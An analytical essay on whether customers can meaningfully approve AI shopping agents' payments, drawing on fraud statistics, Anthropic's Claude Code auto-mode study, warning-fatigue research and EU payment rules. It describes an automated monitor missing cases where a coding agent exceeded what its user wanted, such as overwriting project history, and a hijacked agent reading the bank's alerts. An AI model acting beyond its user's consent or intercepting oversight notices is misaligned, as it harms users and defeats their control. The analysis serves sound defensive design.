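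More recent figures from Ireland suggest that fraud is still growing. Losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million (The Irish Times, *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m*, 2026). More than 10% of the population reported being a victim of fraud that year, compared with 3.9% in 2019 (The Irish Times, *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says*, 2026). These figures also include fraud that didn't involve manipulating the payer, so they show the scale of the problem rather than how often approvals fail.

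An approval, such as a fingerprint, can leave the customer worse off if the bank uses it as a reason not to refund a fraudulent payment. The EBA and ECB suggest that some providers may treat every payment that passed the authentication check as authorised. In 2024, users of payment services bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers, compared with 38% of the losses from card fraud.

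An agent could put a customer in the same position without a phone call. If the agent picks a fake shop, the customer approves a message showing €99 and a plausible name. That confirms the amount and the name, which are the two facts the bank knows. The agent judged the shop to be genuine, and nothing in the message helps the customer check that judgement.

### One dangerous command among many

Software developers have more experience than shoppers with approving an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for their approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. In this mode a second AI system reviews each command, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones.

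Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

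The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also blocked fewer as a session went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

In this experiment, adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers caught only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, and 110 would still have got past both. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that software had flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test that.

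There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to shopping. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had nothing to lose. A customer who sees €900 about to leave their own account has more reason to check, and understands a price more easily than a line of code. Anthropic was also testing its own product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. On the other hand, the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

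A check can also achieve a high blocking rate by blocking everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both kinds of error. The automated check stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from the company's own staff, which is tolerable. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, which shows that people do catch such actions when the work is their own.

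When the check let a risky action through, it had usually recognised the risk but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a developer who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A shopping agent might make a similar mistake if a customer asked for the cheapest shoes and it signed them up for a $15-a-month club to get a discount.

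### Requests that people refuse

In everyday use, developers reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to run single commands, but 39% of its plans for whole tasks.

The figures show that people treat a plan as something they can change. That matters for shopping, where the agent's most likely mistake is to misunderstand what the customer wants. The figures don't show that people are thirteen times better at spotting danger in plans, because most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a developer may reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach. A fair test would hide the same dangerous step in a plan and in a single request, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

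Anthropic found that 62% of developers had at some point switched off approval requests or told the agent not to ask again about certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. A rule that demands constant approval may therefore produce fewer real approvals than intended. Shoppers can't switch off their bank's check as easily, but giving an agent their credentials has much the same effect.

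Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and because an AI model graded the harm.

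Other researchers' studies support the finding that people tire of warnings, but not the idea that they ignore every one. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded the warnings less over time, though the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Spreading requests over a month may therefore not be enough to keep a customer alert.

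In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt measured how people reacted to real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and about a quarter in Chrome, so these warnings usually worked. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, which often appear on harmless sites. People seem to learn which warnings are usually right. Most purchases an agent asks a customer to approve will be fine, so the customer will learn to say yes.

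### Presence and involvement

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view about automated decisions about people, such as whether somebody receives a benefit. "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough," the committee wrote in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, as quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The reviewer also has to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

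A customer who approves a purchase differs from an official who reviews a benefit claim, because the customer's own money is at stake and nobody can overrule a refusal. The three conditions (power to refuse, information and independence) still apply well. A customer who wakes at three in the morning to a message about €99 shoes at shop B has the power to refuse, but the approval is poor on information and independence because the customer may have only a few minutes to decide and knows only what the agent has said about the shoes.

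Crick also summarises a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people often can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the requirement can give false reassurance about a flawed system. Similarly, a regulator that insists on a fingerprint for each payment may feel less need to ask whether the agent is safe.

The committee's report has not yet changed the law. It recommended a bill on AI, but the government made no commitments by its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

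### Four ways to involve the customer

A law or a payment contract could require approval of every purchase, approval of a plan with limits, or fresh approval only above a threshold. It could also let the agent act and give the customer a right to reverse the result. Regulators have so far argued mostly about when the customer's check should happen, but the designs also differ in what information the customer has when making it.

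| Design | What the customer sees | How often the customer is asked | Chance to refuse | Undoing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every purchase | The amount and the shop, and perhaps the basket | Every time | Yes, though the offer may expire | Refusal prevents it; approval may make a refund harder |
| Approval of a plan with limits | The intended products, shops and maximum prices | Once, and again for exceptions | Yes, usually without time pressure | Limits cap the loss, and cancelling the plan stops further purchases |
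| Fresh approval above a threshold | Details of the larger purchases only | Rarely | Yes | Small losses can add up unless there is also a total limit |
| Reversal afterwards | The actual purchase | Never, so the customer has to notice | Only after the event | Depends on the goods and the payment method |

Customers who approve every purchase see the most accurate information about the amount and the shop, because both are final by then, but this design is the worst for keeping their attention.

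A customer who approves a plan is awake when they decide and can check the terms against what they wanted. They can remove an unfamiliar shop or lower the maximum price. But they have to foresee what could go wrong, because an agent can waste money while following a vague plan.

Software can reliably apply a payment threshold, which lets customers focus on approving larger sums. A criminal who controls the agent can get around a €100 threshold by making ten payments of €95, so the running total needs a limit too. The EU's exemption for small payments already has one.

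Reversal lets the customer judge the actual shoes instead of a description of them. It works much better for shoes in the wrong size than for a forgotten subscription. Under the April text of the PSR, customers must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay after they learn of it, and generally within 18 months, so the rule helps only those who check their statements.

Even a customer who notices in time may find the money gone. Total losses from payment fraud rose by 23% in 2024, while the value of fraudulent payments rose by 17%. The EBA and ECB read this as a sign that providers had become less effective at recovering stolen funds. If the bank or the shop refunds the customer, somebody else bears the loss.

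### Forty purchases a month

Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases a month for a household, mostly groceries and other routine goods. The customer could approve each one, or approve one plan at the start of the month with a list of shops, a limit of €80 per purchase and a total budget of €800. Suppose three purchases fall outside the plan and need fresh approval.

| | Each purchase | One plan and three exceptions |
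|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 40 | 4 |
| Decisions a year | 480 | 48 |
| Time until the 50th decision | Five to six weeks | Just over a year |
| Purchases the customer sees before payment | 40 | 3 |

The plan cuts the number of decisions by 90%, but 37 purchases go through unseen. Whether the customer is safer depends on how many bad purchases break the limits and how carefully the customer examines those that do.

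Suppose there are 1,000 bad purchases spread over many households. If customers are asked to approve every purchase and do as well as Anthropic's testers, they stop 136. Suppose instead that customers are asked only about purchases that break the limits of a plan, and that they refuse half of the bad ones. They then stop 300 if 600 of the 1,000 break the limits, but only 100 if 200 do. Both designs stop the same number when 272 break the limits.

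How often customers refuse exceptions matters just as much. If they reviewed exceptions no better than the testers did early in a session, they would refuse 17%. The plan would then have to catch 800 of the 1,000 to match individual approval, so a loose plan would be no improvement. To avoid relying on the customer's attention, the bank could refuse everything outside the limits until the customer changes the plan. The plan would then need to catch only 136 of the 1,000, but the bank would also turn away some good purchases.

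These rates come from a coding experiment and an assumption, so they illustrate the tradeoff between the designs rather than predict what shoppers would do. The budget's protection is more certain, because if an attacker takes over the agent and the limits hold, the household can lose at most €800 a month, however inattentive the customer is. Individual approval has no such cap unless the bank adds one.

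### Four hours before a higher limit

Spending limits protect a customer only if somebody who has taken over the agent, or fooled the customer, can't simply raise them. Article 51 of the Council of the European Union's April text of the PSR addresses this with a four-hour delay before a remote increase takes effect.

Customers can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but the change takes effect only after the existing delay has passed. A criminal who gets into an account at 03:00 and immediately asks to switch off the delay or raise the limit to €5,000 has to wait until 07:00 for either change. The bank must notify the customer immediately when somebody requests a change, when the delay ends and when somebody opts out. The same four-hour delay applies to activating a banking app remotely, which criminals can also use to take control of an account.

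The four-hour delay on raising a limit helps because the customer doesn't have to notice the danger at one particular moment. A victim on the phone to a fake bank employee is under pressure and may approve anything. Four hours later the call has probably ended, and the victim may have mentioned it to somebody. The delay seldom inconveniences honest customers, since people raise their limits far less often than they buy things, but someone who needs a higher limit to buy a €900 laptop in a flash sale may miss the sale.

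The delay has weaknesses that matter for agents. A customer who opted out months ago has no delay when the agent is hijacked. In the example above, a customer asleep from 23:00 to 07:30 would miss both the request and the end of the delay. If the bank sends its notices by text message or email, an agent that reads the customer's messages might see them first. The notices protect the customer better if they go somewhere the agent can't access.

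### Approval for large, rare and irreversible steps

Despite the evidence against constant approval, there is still a case for asking a person to approve some decisions. That case is strong when a step is rare, because the customer hasn't just said yes to 50 others, and when the sum is large enough to justify a few minutes of checking. It is stronger still when nobody can reverse the step later. Anthropic, which has an interest in fewer approvals, still recommends that developers personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

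Asking for approval less often isn't enough. Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fraud victims also approve large payments, and the average fraudulent bank transfer in 2024 was €2,155. A good approval request has to give people information that could change their minds, from a source other than the party that wants them to say yes.

Suppose an agent proposes a non-refundable €2,000 holiday. The airline and the hotel could supply the names, dates and cancellation terms, so that the customer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. The bank could check that the payee's name matches the account. If the seller held the price until the next morning, the customer could refuse without losing money and would have time to notice that the agent had chosen the wrong week.

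The amount of a payment is only a rough guide to whether it needs fresh approval. A €150 pair of shoes is easy to return, while a €100 gift card is worthless as soon as a criminal has the code. A €120 threshold would require approval for the shoes but not for the gift card. Rules could instead require fresh approval for gift cards, non-refundable bookings, transfers to a new payee and similar payments, even when the sum is small.
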